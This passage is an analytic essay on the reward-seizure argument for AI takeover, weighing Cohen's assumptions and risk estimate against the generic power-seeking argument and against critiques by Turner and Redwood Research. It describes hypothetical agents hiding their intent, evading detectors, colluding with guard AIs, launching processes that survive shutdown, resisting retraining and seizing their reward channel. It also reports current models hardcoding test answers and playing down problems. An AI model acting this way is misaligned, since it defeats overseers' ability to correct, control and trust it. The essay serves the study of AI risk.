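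Chess is an exception to the third assumption. For an agent that has only seen chessboards, "winning brings reward" is a far simpler explanation than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. Such an agent could reasonably ignore the second explanation forever. But an agent that does useful work in the world already needs to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to what it must represent. Cohen also expects developers to build advanced agents on top of models that have already learned about the world, as they do today. Superhuman skill at earning reward is therefore not enough for the argument to apply, because the agent must also know that it is a physical system in a larger world.

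The fourth assumption is that the agent can run at least one test without giving up much expected reward. Cohen doubts that human operators could block every such test that a very advanced agent might devise. The expected loss has to include the risk of discovery, though. A robot that waves paper in front of its own camera may alarm its operators, so the agent would need a subtler test than the one in the example. The assumption can also fail if the agent's horizon is short, because even a brief test then takes up a large share of the time over which it maximizes reward.

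Cohen later noticed that the fourth assumption contains a second one, which is that a test is possible at all. An agent that knows it will never see another reward can't compare the two hypotheses, because they no longer predict anything different that it could observe. He argues that it should then maximize a weighted average:

p × (number the camera sees) + (1 − p) × (number on the box)

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so neither part can dominate the other. A capable enough agent could nearly maximize both by putting a 1 in front of the camera and guarding it while also making the world as good as possible. Humans would benefit from this with the magic box, but an ordinary measure of success would not guarantee that. The case matters in practice because developers can stop giving a system rewards once they deploy it. Cohen expects few developers to give up continued learning without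 a special reason, since he thinks it will make advanced agents much more capable.

One of Cohen's designs is meant to break the fifth assumption. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent whose computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who asks questions and enters the rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door. The agent cares only about rewards within the current episode and can't affect the outside world until the episode is over, so power outside the room is useless to it. It could still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards. The arrangement is slow and awkward, and Cohen doesn't expect developers to adopt it widely unless the law requires physical containment.

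He offers less support for the sixth assumption, which is nearly part of what he means by a dangerously advanced agent. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be able to outwit humanity in a contest over resources and infrastructure doubts that such agents will exist.

### From controlling the signal to disempowering humans

An agent that has adopted the proximal hypothesis wants the camera to keep seeing a 1. It could tape the paper in place, but its operators would notice and turn it off. If the agent cares equally about each of the next 1,000 steps and its operators catch it after 10, taping the paper earns 10, while ordinary work at 0.6 per step earns 600. So an agent that can't yet protect the paper does better by continuing to work.

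The same applies if the agent can edit the memory cell that holds its reward. In the interview, one host suggested that this would be easier than conquering the world, so a clever agent would do it first and perhaps stop there. Cohen replied that an agent with a maximal number in its memory would still expect people to shut it down the next day. Editing the cell could be part of the best plan, but only if the agent also kept humans away from the computer.

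The argument moves from tampering to takeover because humans are the most likely source of interference, since they want the agent to do its job and can disconnect it. In the photograph example, the agent might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph from the camera. It would then turn to less likely threats. Cohen told the University of Oxford that the agent could always use more energy to build "an ever-more-secure fortress" around its sensors, and would do so even to guard against a comet. Humans need some of the same energy to grow food. The severity of this conflict depends on how much extra security would be worth the resources it takes, which is a separate question.

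This step also needs the agent to care about the distant future, which none of the six assumptions requires. That requirement comes from Cohen's description of the agents he is worried about, which plan over the long term using a learned model of the real world. In the interview, he agreed that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave this way.

He also considers several ways humans might try to keep control. An off switch might not help, because the agent could already have started a second program whose only task is to secure the original agent's reward. That program would keep running after the original agent had stopped.

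Humans could use other AI systems as guards, but Cohen argues that if the guards also maximize reward, the more advanced agent can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally powerful agents could make a similar deal, since the same defence against comets would protect both. This reasoning is persuasive only for guards that maximize reward. Cohen's essay holds that a system trained purely to imitate humans has no such incentive to gain power, so it might not accept the offer.

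Designers might instead try to detect the plan before the agent acts. Cohen suggests never giving a reward above 0.9 and then checking the rewards the agent predicts for its own plans. A prediction of 1 would show that the agent expects to take control of the reward signal. He thinks a reliable detector of this sort would be valuable if developers shut down any agent that set it off. But if they instead trained the agent to avoid setting it off, the agent would have a reason to plan for the highest reward that escapes detection.

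Because a capable agent would wait, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence that it is safe. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues proposed in their 2024 article on regulation that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. The argument is also hard to test on such agents, because if it is right, they will look harmless until they are able to win. Less capable or less patient agents might tamper openly, and their behaviour can at least show whether training on reward produces the motive to tamper.

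### Cohen's estimate of the risk

Cohen wrote his essay for a prize competition run by the philanthropic Future Fund. The question was how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be if developers built AI with general human-level abilities by 2070. Cohen listed the ways humanity might survive and added up their probabilities, whereas Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe.

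| Route to survival | Cohen's optimistic probability |
|---|---|
| Governments outlaw the dangerous kinds of AI everywhere that matters, and enforce the ban | 20% |
| One group or a few groups stop everyone from deploying it, using conventional means or weaker AI | 15% |
| They do so using a dangerously advanced AI that breaks at least one of the six assumptions | 13% |
| Hardly anyone builds it carelessly, although nobody is stopping them | 3% |
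| Careless developers build it, but every one of their agents breaks at least one assumption | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

The total leaves a risk of at least 39%, which Cohen rounds down to "greater than 35%" in his conclusion. He chose figures he thought generous to optimists. For the first route, he put the chance of suitable laws in every wealthy, livable country at 30%, and the chance that governments would also enforce them at 20%. The laws would have to cover all these countries because a researcher who wanted to build such an agent could move.

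Adding the figures is also generous, because it assumes that no two of the routes could occur together. If the routes were independent, the same figures would give a 48% chance of survival and a 52% risk. Cohen also points out that an AI system to which his argument didn't apply could still be dangerous for other reasons.

The estimate is most sensitive to the last route. Cohen concedes that individual assumptions could often fail. He gives a 40% chance that the second fails for at least 40% of the very advanced agents that careless developers run, and a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30% of them. But he supposes that a single agent satisfying all six assumptions would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and it is unlikely that every agent would have a flaw that makes it safe.

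That reasoning works well if agents escape the argument for unrelated reasons, but badly if the argument contains a general mistake. For example, if training on reward never produces agents that pursue reward, the first assumption as Cohen understands it fails for all of them at once. A reader who thinks this is 50% likely would have to raise the last figure from 10% to at least 50%. The total would then exceed 100%, so Cohen's method would no longer set any minimum risk. Treating the routes as independent would give a risk of about 29%. His figure is therefore best read as the risk for someone who already finds the six assumptions convincing.

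### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea that a reward-maximizing agent would corrupt its own reward is older than the magic box. Everitt and colleagues credit Ring and Orseau (2011) with the "delusion box" problem, in which an agent can control what it observes and so make the world appear however it likes. They distinguish this problem from tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward. Holding paper in front of the camera tampers with the program's input.

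Their main example is a small grid in which an agent earns reward for each diamond it brings to a goal area and loses reward for each rock. If the agent can change the reward function so that rocks count in its favour, it may collect rocks and prevent its users from correcting the function. Their analysis uses diagrams of what can affect what, which can prove that an agent has no instrumental goal to tamper but can't prove that it has one, so their conclusions are more cautious than Cohen's. They concentrate on designs that remove the incentive to tamper.

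In one of those designs, the agent judges every plan by the current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the function later. Cohen objects that the agent would still gain by controlling the function's input. Everitt and colleagues have a separate remedy for that, but Cohen argues that it works only if designers can give the agent an accurate model of the world, which they can't do outside simple environments.

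Cohen and colleagues had already made the step to takeover in their 2019 paper about the sealed room. They wrote that an agent able to take over the world and neutralize every threat could give itself maximal reward for the rest of its existence, and called this "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". They also described it as an instance of instrumental convergence, so at that point they did not present reward seizure as a rival to the generic argument. In the later interview, Cohen said that past arguments about AI risk had overlooked that both hypotheses fit the agent's experience, which he used the magic box to illustrate.

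In January 2023 Cohen and Osborne presented their concerns to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, as witnesses for its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). The Independent reported that Cohen compared the agent to a dog that learns tricks for treats and then finds the treat cupboard.

### A version without the experiment

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues published a version in 2025 in which the agent can reach the same conclusion by reasoning alone. They compare the agent to a bear cub that learns to behave well in return for fish. Once it is an adult grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hand and has little reason to care what the trainer wants.

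An AI system's reward is a number in computer memory. Reinforcement learning theory places the mechanism that delivers this number outside the environment the agent acts in. But real computers are part of the world, so a general-purpose agent might be able to reach the one that holds its rewards.

A simple agent may only learn to associate high rewards with doing what people ask. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent with a good understanding of machine learning could see that all its past successes had the same cause, the computer writing a high value to a particular memory location. It could then conclude that if it wrote the value itself, that would count as perfect performance on every future task. It would also get the maximum reward at every time step, not just when it satisfied a request.

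As in the earlier argument, the agent would expect humans to stop the tampering if they discovered it, so it would hide its intentions and gather power until it had a workable plan to take over. In the meantime, it might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting misalignment maximal, because an agent that completely overwrites its rewards can get them without satisfying any human wish.

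This version doesn't require an easy test, which helps explain how an agent that never tampered during training could start afterwards, but it does require the agent to understand how its developers trained it. That requirement looks less demanding as AI systems do more AI research, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers are deliberately improving the systems' research skills.

Their claim that tampering is the uniquely correct lesson to draw from training is harder to accept. An agent that understands the computer can work out which number the training procedure reads, but it could still care about the requests, which fit its past rewards equally well. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by considering an agent already motivated by reward. They also suppose that such an agent keeps pursuing the rewards it anticipates after deployment, even if none arrive. On Cohen's analysis,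 an agent that knows it will receive no more rewards can't rule out the distal hypothesis and should put effort into satisfying both that hypothesis and its rival, so it would be less than maximally misaligned.

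## Which premises the two arguments share and which they do not

Both arguments end with humans failing to stop a capable agent that has a plan for taking control. They differ mostly in how the agent acquired its goals.

| Premise | Generic power-seeking argument | Reward-seizure argument |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | Training goes wrong in some way and leaves a goal that humans didn't intend | The agent learns from reward and comes to pursue the reward itself |
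| Distribution over goals | Most versions need one, to show that goals favouring power are likely | None, because the argument names the goal |
| Orthogonality | High intelligence can go with almost any final goal | High intelligence can go with one goal, reward |
| Instrumental reasoning | Great power helps with a wide range of goals, by enough to outweigh its costs | Great power helps to keep the reward high, by enough to outweigh its costs |
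| Horizon | Long enough to gain power and then use it | The same, and long enough to make any test worthwhile |
| Continued learning from reward | Not needed | Cohen's version needs it for the test; the version by Bengio and colleagues needs an agent that keeps pursuing the rewards it anticipates |
| Access to the reward process | Not needed | Some action within the agent's reach must change the reward it receives |
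| Capability to win | Needed | Needed |

A toy program from *Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey by members of DeepMind's safety team, helps show the overlap. The survey credits the program to their colleague Rohin Shah. It lists all possible plans, predicts the consequences of each, scores them on some measure M, and carries out the plan with the highest score. Suppose M is the number of paperclips. Printing nonsense forever scores about zero. Ordering paperclips with the designers' money until they notice scores about a million. Secretly breaking into other data centres until nobody can switch the program off, and then making paperclips, scores vastly higher.

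If only M changes, to the total reward the agent will ever receive, the plans rank in much the same way. Printing nonsense earns little, taping a 1 in front of the camera earns full reward until the operators notice, and securing the camera first earns the most.

Shah expects training to produce something that approximates this program's choices, not the exact program, which would take far too much computation. He considers the form of that approximation a key uncertainty. He also requires M to be "resource-unbounded", meaning that an agent with far more resources could score far higher. Paperclips clearly qualify. Reward has a maximum at each step, so it qualifies only if extra resources keep adding a worthwhile amount of security.

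The formal work on power-seeking also overlaps with the reward argument. Tarsney points out that the earlier theorems assume an agent that maximizes, or was trained to maximize, a discounted sum of rewards. That agent is therefore a reward maximizer of a sort, although it cannot tamper with its reward.

The two arguments differ in what the agent wants power for. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, treats control of the reward channel as a separate reason for conflict, "not reducible to 'more physical resources'". An agent that wants energy and materials might cooperate with humans while it builds an industrial base elsewhere in the solar system, and so become less dependent on them without fighting them. But if the agent wants to keep its reward at the maximum, it has to gain control of particular machines, which humans hold at the start. Potapov thinks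 expansion into space could make this conflict more or less likely, because distant missions need looser supervision, which would weaken human control over the agent's feedback.

### Why one goal might be enough

The generic argument depends on a claim about goals that no training process has yet produced. Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorem rely on this, but they don't apply to the reward-seizure argument, which concerns a single goal. If an agent wants reward, the argument doesn't require knowing what proportion of other goals would also have led it to seek power.

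The other two general theses also become narrower in the reward argument. Orthogonality becomes the claim that a highly intelligent agent could want reward and not come to see it as pointless, which is easier to accept than the claim that intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal. Instrumental convergence becomes the claim that controlling the reward process, and then protecting it, brings more reward. A defender can argue for this directly from how reinforcement learning works, without showing that power would also help an agent that wants paperclips or a cure for cancer.

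Naming the goal also helps with the step that Thorstad considers weakest, from an agent that wants some power to one that would disempower humanity to get it. He would refuse to rob a bank because he values things besides money. An agent that values only reward has nothing to weigh against it, so disempowering humanity matters to the agent only if it affects the reward. This is an extreme case of what Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting. Defenders of the generic argument have to show that training would produce such underweighting, whereas in the reward-seizure argument it follows from the description of the agent.

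The reward argument also explains where the bad goal comes from. *Threat Model Literature Review* criticizes Carlsmith's report for not explaining how developers would end up with the dangerous systems it describes, and for making it hard to come up with concrete research questions. The review credits Cohen's paper with assumptions clear enough for researchers to dispute and perhaps address.

The strongest case that the reward-seizure argument needs fewer premises is that anyone who accepts that an advanced agent will maximize long-term reward can set aside the debate about the space of possible goals. They still need to establish whether the agent can reach its reward process, whether securing it is worth a takeover, and whether the agent would win.

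### What the saving costs

Cohen's argument can omit these premises because of how it describes the agent, and critics can reject that description. *Threat Model Literature Review* adds an assumption 0 before Cohen's six, which is that the agent plans over the long term to optimize a goal in an unknown environment. The reviewers call this assumption non-obvious and object that the argument takes the agent to be maximizing reward "without justification", when the agent might have learned a different goal.

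Both arguments assume that AI systems pursue goals coherently over long periods. Someone who rejects the generic argument because real systems may not do this has the same reason to reject the reward-seizure argument. Thorstad notes that many arguments for power-seeking assume that artificial agents can be accurately modeled as optimizing goals, often by maximizing expected utility. He says this "may not be obvious" but doesn't pursue the doubt.

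Clark's version of the generic argument is unusually explicit about what such coherence involves. It assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, that its preferences never run in a circle, that they don't jump when probabilities change slightly, and that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles never reverses its preference between them. Under these conditions, a single number can represent how much the agent values each outcome. Clark accepts that his argument doesn't apply to agents like those proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which fail the first condition because their preferences are deliberately left incomplete, so that they have no preference between early and late shutdown.

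A reward maximizer meets all four conditions automatically, because it ranks its options by their expected total reward. The reward argument looks shorter than Clark's because calling a system a "reward maximizer" already assumes everything that Clark spells out.

The generic argument can be narrowed in the same way. Clark's version needs only a single goal that requires the agent to keep operating, not a distribution over goals. A defender could go further and stipulate an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the distant future. Like the reward argument, this argument would need only one instance of orthogonality and one of instrumental reasoning. Hardly anyone would be alarmed by it, because there is no particular reason to expect such an agent. The reward argument is stronger than the paperclip argument only to the extent that training on reward makes reward a more likely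 goal.

The reward-seizure argument assumes a specific goal, which makes its later steps easier to establish. But this premise is less likely to be true than the broader premise that an AI is misaligned in some way. A reward-seeker that would seize its reward is one kind of misaligned agent, so a takeover by a reward-seeker can't be more probable than a takeover by a misaligned agent of any kind.

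How much this matters depends on how secure the narrower premise is. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gives at most a 10% chance that his first assumption, which he takes to cover the pursuit of reward, fails for at least 5% of the very advanced agents that careless developers would run. He therefore treats this premise as nearly certain, while his critics consider it the main mistake.

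For the last step to be easier, the premise also has to be that the agent cares about reward and very little else. An agent that wanted reward the way Thorstad wants his salary, alongside fairness and other people's welfare, might decline to seize reward.

The objection defeats the claim that the reward argument assumes less overall, because the argument assumes less about goals in general but more about one particular goal. However, the assumption about that goal is easier to test. Researchers can train systems on reward and look for signs that they pursue it, whereas no experiment can sample the space of all possible goals.

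### Specification gaming or goal misgeneralization?

Researchers also disagree about what kind of failure the reward argument describes. *Threat Model Literature Review* sorts arguments for AI catastrophe by the technical cause of the catastrophe and how that cause leads to it. Among the arguments in which a misaligned system seeks power, it attributes only Cohen's to specification gaming alone. It attributes two others to goal misgeneralization alone, and Carlsmith's and several more to a mixture of both causes. The review's example is an agent rewarded for keeping a room at a set temperature. The agent learns that its reward depends on the sensor's reading, so it tampers with the sensor.

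Bengio and colleagues, who include Cohen, instead call reward tampering a kind of goal misgeneralization. Each label fits a different stage. While the camera has a clear view of the magic box, every reward is correct, so an agent that first tampers after such training has generalized from correct feedback in a way the designers didn't want. Once the agent holds up the paper, it receives a reward of 1 for something the designers didn't want. That feedback is wrong, and an agent that learns from it is gaming the specification. Cohen's agent learns from such a test, while the agent that Bengio and colleagues describe can reach the same conclusion without ever receiving an undeserved reward.

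Whether the failure is labeled one of specification or generalization affects how much the reward-seizure argument has to prove. If it is purely a failure of specification, the fault lies in the reward process, and it might seem that any agent good enough at earning reward will end up tampering. If it is a failure of generalization, a defender has to explain why the agent learned to want reward rather than the task itself or any of the many other things that accompanied high scores just as reliably. The generic argument needs the same sort of premise about learned goals.

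Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why this explanation is needed. An agent in a video game earned reward only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway. The reward had been correct, but the agent had learned neither to collect coins nor to look for whatever produced reward. The experiment shows that a correct reward and successful training don't settle what an agent wants, though such a simple agent gives little guidance about what a far more capable one would learn.

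An agent could learn from the test with the paper where its reward comes from, but if it cares about the state of the world, it could still have no wish to cover the camera. Describing the failure only as specification gaming therefore leaves out a premise about motivation, and the reviewers' own complaint about missing justification is about that premise.

### Seizing the reward without wanting it

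An agent might also seize its reward process for reasons other than wanting reward. Quintin Pope, a critic of Cohen's first assumption, has remarked that an AI system would probably want control of the button that delivers its reward, if only to stop training from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. He classes this as convergent power-seeking, not reward-seeking.

The assistant in the earlier example, whose final goal is to spread a political view, has a reason to take over the ratings even if it places no value on a high score, because retraining might remove that goal. This applies Bostrom's point about agents protecting their final goals to the mechanism developers use to change those goals.

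So if an AI system took control of its reward, that alone wouldn't show that the reward-seizure argument was right. The system's next actions would be more informative. A reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum and keep it there. The political assistant would choose whichever ratings left its network unchanged, or stop the training altogether, and might then turn to politics.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra describes a path to AI takeover without deciding between the two motives. In her 2022 scenario, a company uses human feedback to train a single model, Alex, on a wide variety of tasks. She assumes that companies are racing to build powerful systems, that this kind of training can produce systems able to advance science and technology, and that the company takes only basic precautions against a takeover. Alex learns to plan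 creatively toward open-ended, long-term goals. It also learns how its developers train it and how its human evaluators think. While humans remain in control, it can earn more reward by appearing safe than by being honest, because evaluators sometimes reward the wrong thing.

The company then puts many copies of Alex to work on research, and human control weakens. Alex might want to maximize reward, or its training might have left it with some other goal. Cotra argues that in either case, seizing power would let Alex decide permanently how to use its own time and resources, and that Alex would have reason to defend itself against humans who tried to regain control.

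Some invented figures show how this changes the debate. Suppose there is a 40% chance that training produces a reward-seeker, a 40% chance that it produces an agent with some other misaligned long-term goal, and a 20% chance that it produces neither. Suppose also that the reward-seeker would attempt a takeover with probability 75% and the other misaligned agent with probability 25%. The overall chance of an attempt is

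0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 40%

How much refuting the reward argument lowers the estimated risk of takeover depends on what the agents want instead of reward. Suppose a critic proves that training never produces reward-seekers. If the agents that would have been reward-seekers have other misaligned long-term goals, the risk falls to 20%. If they have no dangerous long-term goal, it falls to 10%.

Cotra's argument holds even if we are uncertain about Alex's goal, but it depends entirely on Alex having become a capable long-term planner. *Threat Model Literature Review* suggests that her detailed account of training may be unnecessary, since any process that produced a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat. By the same reasoning, evidence that training doesn't produce such planners would count against both branches.

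### Which remedies block which route

The two arguments differ most clearly over what developers could do. The obvious remedy, a reward that measures exactly what people want, does not block the reward-seizure route, as the magic box example shows.

A better reward could help with the generic route if the agent learns to pursue what the reward measures, but the coin experiment shows that it may not. Even if it does, researchers disagree about whether that would be enough. Bengio and colleagues expect that a perfectly specified safety goal would minimize the danger from instrumental goals, though they doubt that anyone can write one. Clark argues that even a correct goal of promoting human welfare, which would rule out killing everyone, might not stop the agent from quietly neutralizing the few people able to override it.

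Clark estimates that there are around 20,000 such people, counting the staff of leading AI laboratories and their regulators, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, sacrificing all of theirs would reduce the total by about 2.5 millionths, so a small gain from escaping oversight could outweigh the loss. This calculation applies only to an agent that sees no value in correction, because an agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason to leave them in charge.

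A shorter horizon would block both routes, because it removes the period in which the agent would benefit from a takeover. Bengio and colleagues list it among the ways to make agents safer, but it is hard to achieve. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, Carlsmith thinks that nobody knows how to reliably give systems short-sighted objectives and that developers have strong incentives not to. The reward route might be easier to block in this way. If an agent really does maximize the reward its developers define, they can define it to cover only the next few minutes. But if it has picked up some other goal, they can't choose how far into the future that goal extends.

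An agent that cares only about its very next reward is less useful. When Cohen described such an agent, a host of Hear This Idea compared it to a dog learning a trick. Cohen replied that a real dog probably plans further ahead, since it may come into the room where its owner is in order to do the trick and get the treat. He thought a completely short-sighted dog could probably still learn tricks but would have no reason to come into the room first. Developers who want an AI system to run a company or a long research project need one that plans ahead, as the ordinary dog does.

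Developers could also stop giving the agent rewards when they deploy it. This interferes with Cohen's version of the reward-seizure argument, which relies on a test, but helps less against the version by Bengio and colleagues, which doesn't. Generic power-seeking also remains possible, because an agent that wants paperclips keeps wanting them after the rewards stop. It no longer has Pope's reason to seize the reward button, since pressing the button wouldn't change its values, but it still has a reason to stop humans from switching it off or resuming its training.

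Another proposal is to keep the agent uncertain about its goal and have it learn the goal from people. Clark accepts that this can reverse his conclusion, because an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it treats a human's decision to switch it off as good evidence that it was doing something wrong. But Cohen's agent also starts out uncertain about its goal, and this uncertainty leads it to experiment. Cohen and colleagues extend their argument to agents that infer what a human wants from the human's behaviour. That behaviour is also a message that reaches the agent through a physical process, and they argue that no observation can separate the message from what it was meant to convey. A remedy for generic power-seeking could therefore leave the risk of reward seizure in place.

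Everitt and colleagues propose a design that removes the agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function. But if the current function is a poor measure of what people want, the agent still has the wrong goal, and the generic power-seeking argument applies to it.

Remedies that stop the agent from maximizing anything over the long term avoid this trade-off. For example, Cohen exempts agents that developers tie closely to imitating humans, and such agents would also lack the single-minded goal that the generic argument usually assumes. He doesn't regard them as perfectly safe. In his essay on the risk, he says an agent with no incentive to gain power might still seek it because training optimized its behaviour imperfectly, but he expects such failures to become rarer as agents improve.

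## Does training on reward produce an agent that pursues reward?

The reward-seizure argument concerns an agent that is already trying to get reward. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, argued in a 2022 essay that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such an agent. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, a robot that earns reward by putting trash in a bin would count if it preferred a filthy room and a rising reward counter to a clean room and a counter stuck at zero.

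### Reward as reinforcement

Turner starts from what the training algorithm does with the reward. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash away. Each press changes the robot's network so that the computations that led to the action become more likely to run in similar situations. At that moment the network was presumably processing the trash, the bin and the position of the robot's arm, so the press strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice trash, reach for it and drop it in the bin, even if the robot has no representation of the button.

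The robot may eventually learn what the button does, but Turner sees no reason why it would then want to seize the button. Pressing it would strengthen the robot's tendency to press it again, and a robot that cares about clean rooms can foresee that it would end up caring about them less. He gives the same explanation for why most people don't try to stimulate their own reward circuitry.

This is only partly reassuring, because a robot that protects its final goals in this way would also have a reason to resist retraining.

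Turner disputes the argument that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, Turner points out, yet few people care mainly about that. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours a robot that likes reaching red objects as much as it favours one that likes reward.

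Reinforcement learning theory seems to offer a stronger reply, because some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest possible reward, and that policy could include seizing the button. Turner points out that the proofs assume conditions that real training doesn't meet. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real systems explore far less. If the robot never presses the button during training, no reward can reinforce pressing it.

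Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earned, without learning a model of the environment to plan with. Developers train language models with methods of this kind. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans to maximize reward, would kill everyone and seize its reward, but he doesn't think real training approaches AIXI. Cohen's agent, which plans far ahead using a learned model of the world, is closer to AIXI than to the trash robot. So Turner and Cohen disagree partly about whether future systems will be more like Cohen's agent or the trash robot.

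He has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, when a system doesn't yet have a concept of reward. But language models are trained on text about reward and AI systems that pursue it before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. In a later essay he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

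### What an unfamiliar game requires

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen's defence of his first assumption depends on tasks where the agent can't know in advance what earns reward, such as the series of unfamiliar video games. When he raised these on Twitter, a critic answered that an agent could play as people do, starting with expectations about what counts as success and then adjusting them. Cohen replied that if the score measures success, working out what causes success and doing it is the same as working out what causes reward and doing it.

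An example that the writer Gwern Branwen takes from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick shows that even a model-free method can produce an agent of this kind. A network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and if training stops and the reward moves to the right, it keeps pulling the left one out of habit. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can instead be trained with a record of its past rewards as input. When the reward moves, this network switches to the right lever after a handful of unrewarded pulls, even though its weights no longer change, because it responds to where the reward is.

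A network can respond to reward without wanting it. Someone heating a house watches the thermometer to learn which valves raise the reading, but doesn't want to raise it by holding a match under the thermometer. In the lever task, the network gets the payoff only when it picks the right lever, and always when it does, so we can't tell from this example whether it treats reward as its aim or as evidence about which lever is right.

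A commenter on Cohen's essay used the example of a monk to make a similar distinction between understanding where reward comes from and seeking it. The monk may work out that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but he declines them because taking them would redirect his goals toward the drug.

Cohen answered that his first assumption is about what the agent will do, not just what it can do, and that the agent's hypotheses about its environment cover how rewards arise. He regretted that the wording didn't make clear that the agent deliberately models the origin of reward, but maintained that it entails this. The commenter replied that the monk models it too.

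Cohen also argued that final motives need not matter. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to go in. Similarly, if an agent is trying to maximize its reward, we can predict what follows whether it wants reward for its own sake or because it likes video games. A commenter objected that a player who likes games doesn't want a high score that comes from cheating. Such a player would behave like a reward maximizer only if "reward" meant the score it would have received without cheating.

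That objection applies to the magic box, because holding a paper marked "1" in front of the camera is cheating in this sense. The comparison with Snowden works only if we already know that the agent is pursuing the number the camera reads. Cohen's argument therefore makes it likely that a capable agent will study its reward closely, but not that it will prefer an undeserved reward to a deserved one. However, the agent would have to acquire the player's dislike of cheating, and training gives it no reason to do so if cheating is rewarded as much as honest play.

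The two sides also drew different conclusions from human behavior. Turner takes people's lack of interest in maximizing their own dopamine as evidence that learning from reward doesn't produce a desire for reward. Cohen's essay attributes this lack of interest to innate drives. It argues that evolution must have supplied some goals directly, because people feel sexual attraction, for example, before they experience its rewards. The commenter said Cohen had misread his critics, whose account of the brain includes inborn reward circuits and learning by prediction as well as learning from reward.

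If Cohen is right about people, language models may also acquire goals from a source other than reward, because they learn to imitate human writing before developers train them on reward. A system trained on reward from scratch would fit his argument better.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked which motives training would favour. His 2025 model treats a motive as a pattern in the network that pushes it towards certain actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to high reward. A motive therefore gains influence if acting on it leads to high reward, whether or not reward is its goal.

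A coding assistant's reward might combine the number of tests its program passes with a score from a second network. Several very different assistants could earn the maximum reward. They would behave differently if their developers honestly offered each one full control of its own reward on an isolated computer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls this an honest test.

| What the assistant wants | Why it scores well in training | What it does in an honest test |
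|---|---|---|
| High reward on the current task (a reward-seeker) | Reward is its aim | Sets its reward to the maximum, if it believes the offer |
| To be the system that developers put to use (an influence-seeker) | Training would weaken it if it scored badly | Declines, so that developers won't replace it |
| Something that happens later, such as the production of many paperclips (a schemer) | It needs influence after training to get what it wants | Probably declines, because retraining would end its plans |
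| A mixture of narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing the second network | Together its aims cover everything that earns reward | Depends on the mixture |

Mallen calls the reward-seeker and the influence-seeker "fitness-seekers" because each wants either to be selected or something that leads directly to selection. The table leaves out an assistant that wants only what its developers intend, because such an assistant doesn't always earn the maximum reward. If a test contains an error, for example, a correct program fails it, while every assistant in the table would write a program that passes.

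"Reward" could also mean several things. The assistant might want a high value for the number that updates its network, the copy of that number in a log file, or the score that the second network would give. All three have the same value unless someone tampers with them. If the assistant could edit the log without changing the update, its behaviour would show which one it wanted. If it wanted the log entry, training would stop favouring that goal.

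Since all these assistants can score equally well, the outcome depends on what else the training process favours, and Mallen considers several possibilities. A single motive that applies to every task gets reinforced on every task, which favours reward-seekers, influence-seekers and schemers over a mixture. A schemer also has to work out why scoring well serves its distant goal. If that reasoning never makes a difference during training, it might disappear, leaving an agent that just wants to score well. But there are many possible distant goals and relatively few ways to want reward, which would favour schemers if training picked at random. One commenter objected that such counting is weak evidence unless it accounts for which goals neural networks tend to learn, which is close to Thorstad's complaint about the power-seeking theorem.

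Mallen also doubts that training will push any real system to the maximum reward. Many current models finish training without discovering some of the cheats that would have earned reward, so they stay closer to what they learned from human text. A model that happens to be caught and penalized the first few times it tries a certain cheat may also never try a subtler version that would have worked.

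Cohen's first assumption is therefore possible but far from secure. Redwood Research concludes that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also find other fitness-seekers plausible, and that there is no special reason to think reward-seekers are the most likely. If developers notice an assistant grabbing reward and train that behaviour away, they may produce an influence-seeker or a schemer that passes their tests. Both aim to stay in use, so they more closely resemble the agents in the generic power-seeking argument.

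### Cheating and its motives

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a follow-up from May 2026, argues that misbehaviour in current systems increasingly looks like fitness-seeking, though still somewhat incoherent. Examples include writing expected test answers directly into a program and playing down problems in finished work. Many people have taken such behaviour as proof that Turner was wrong.

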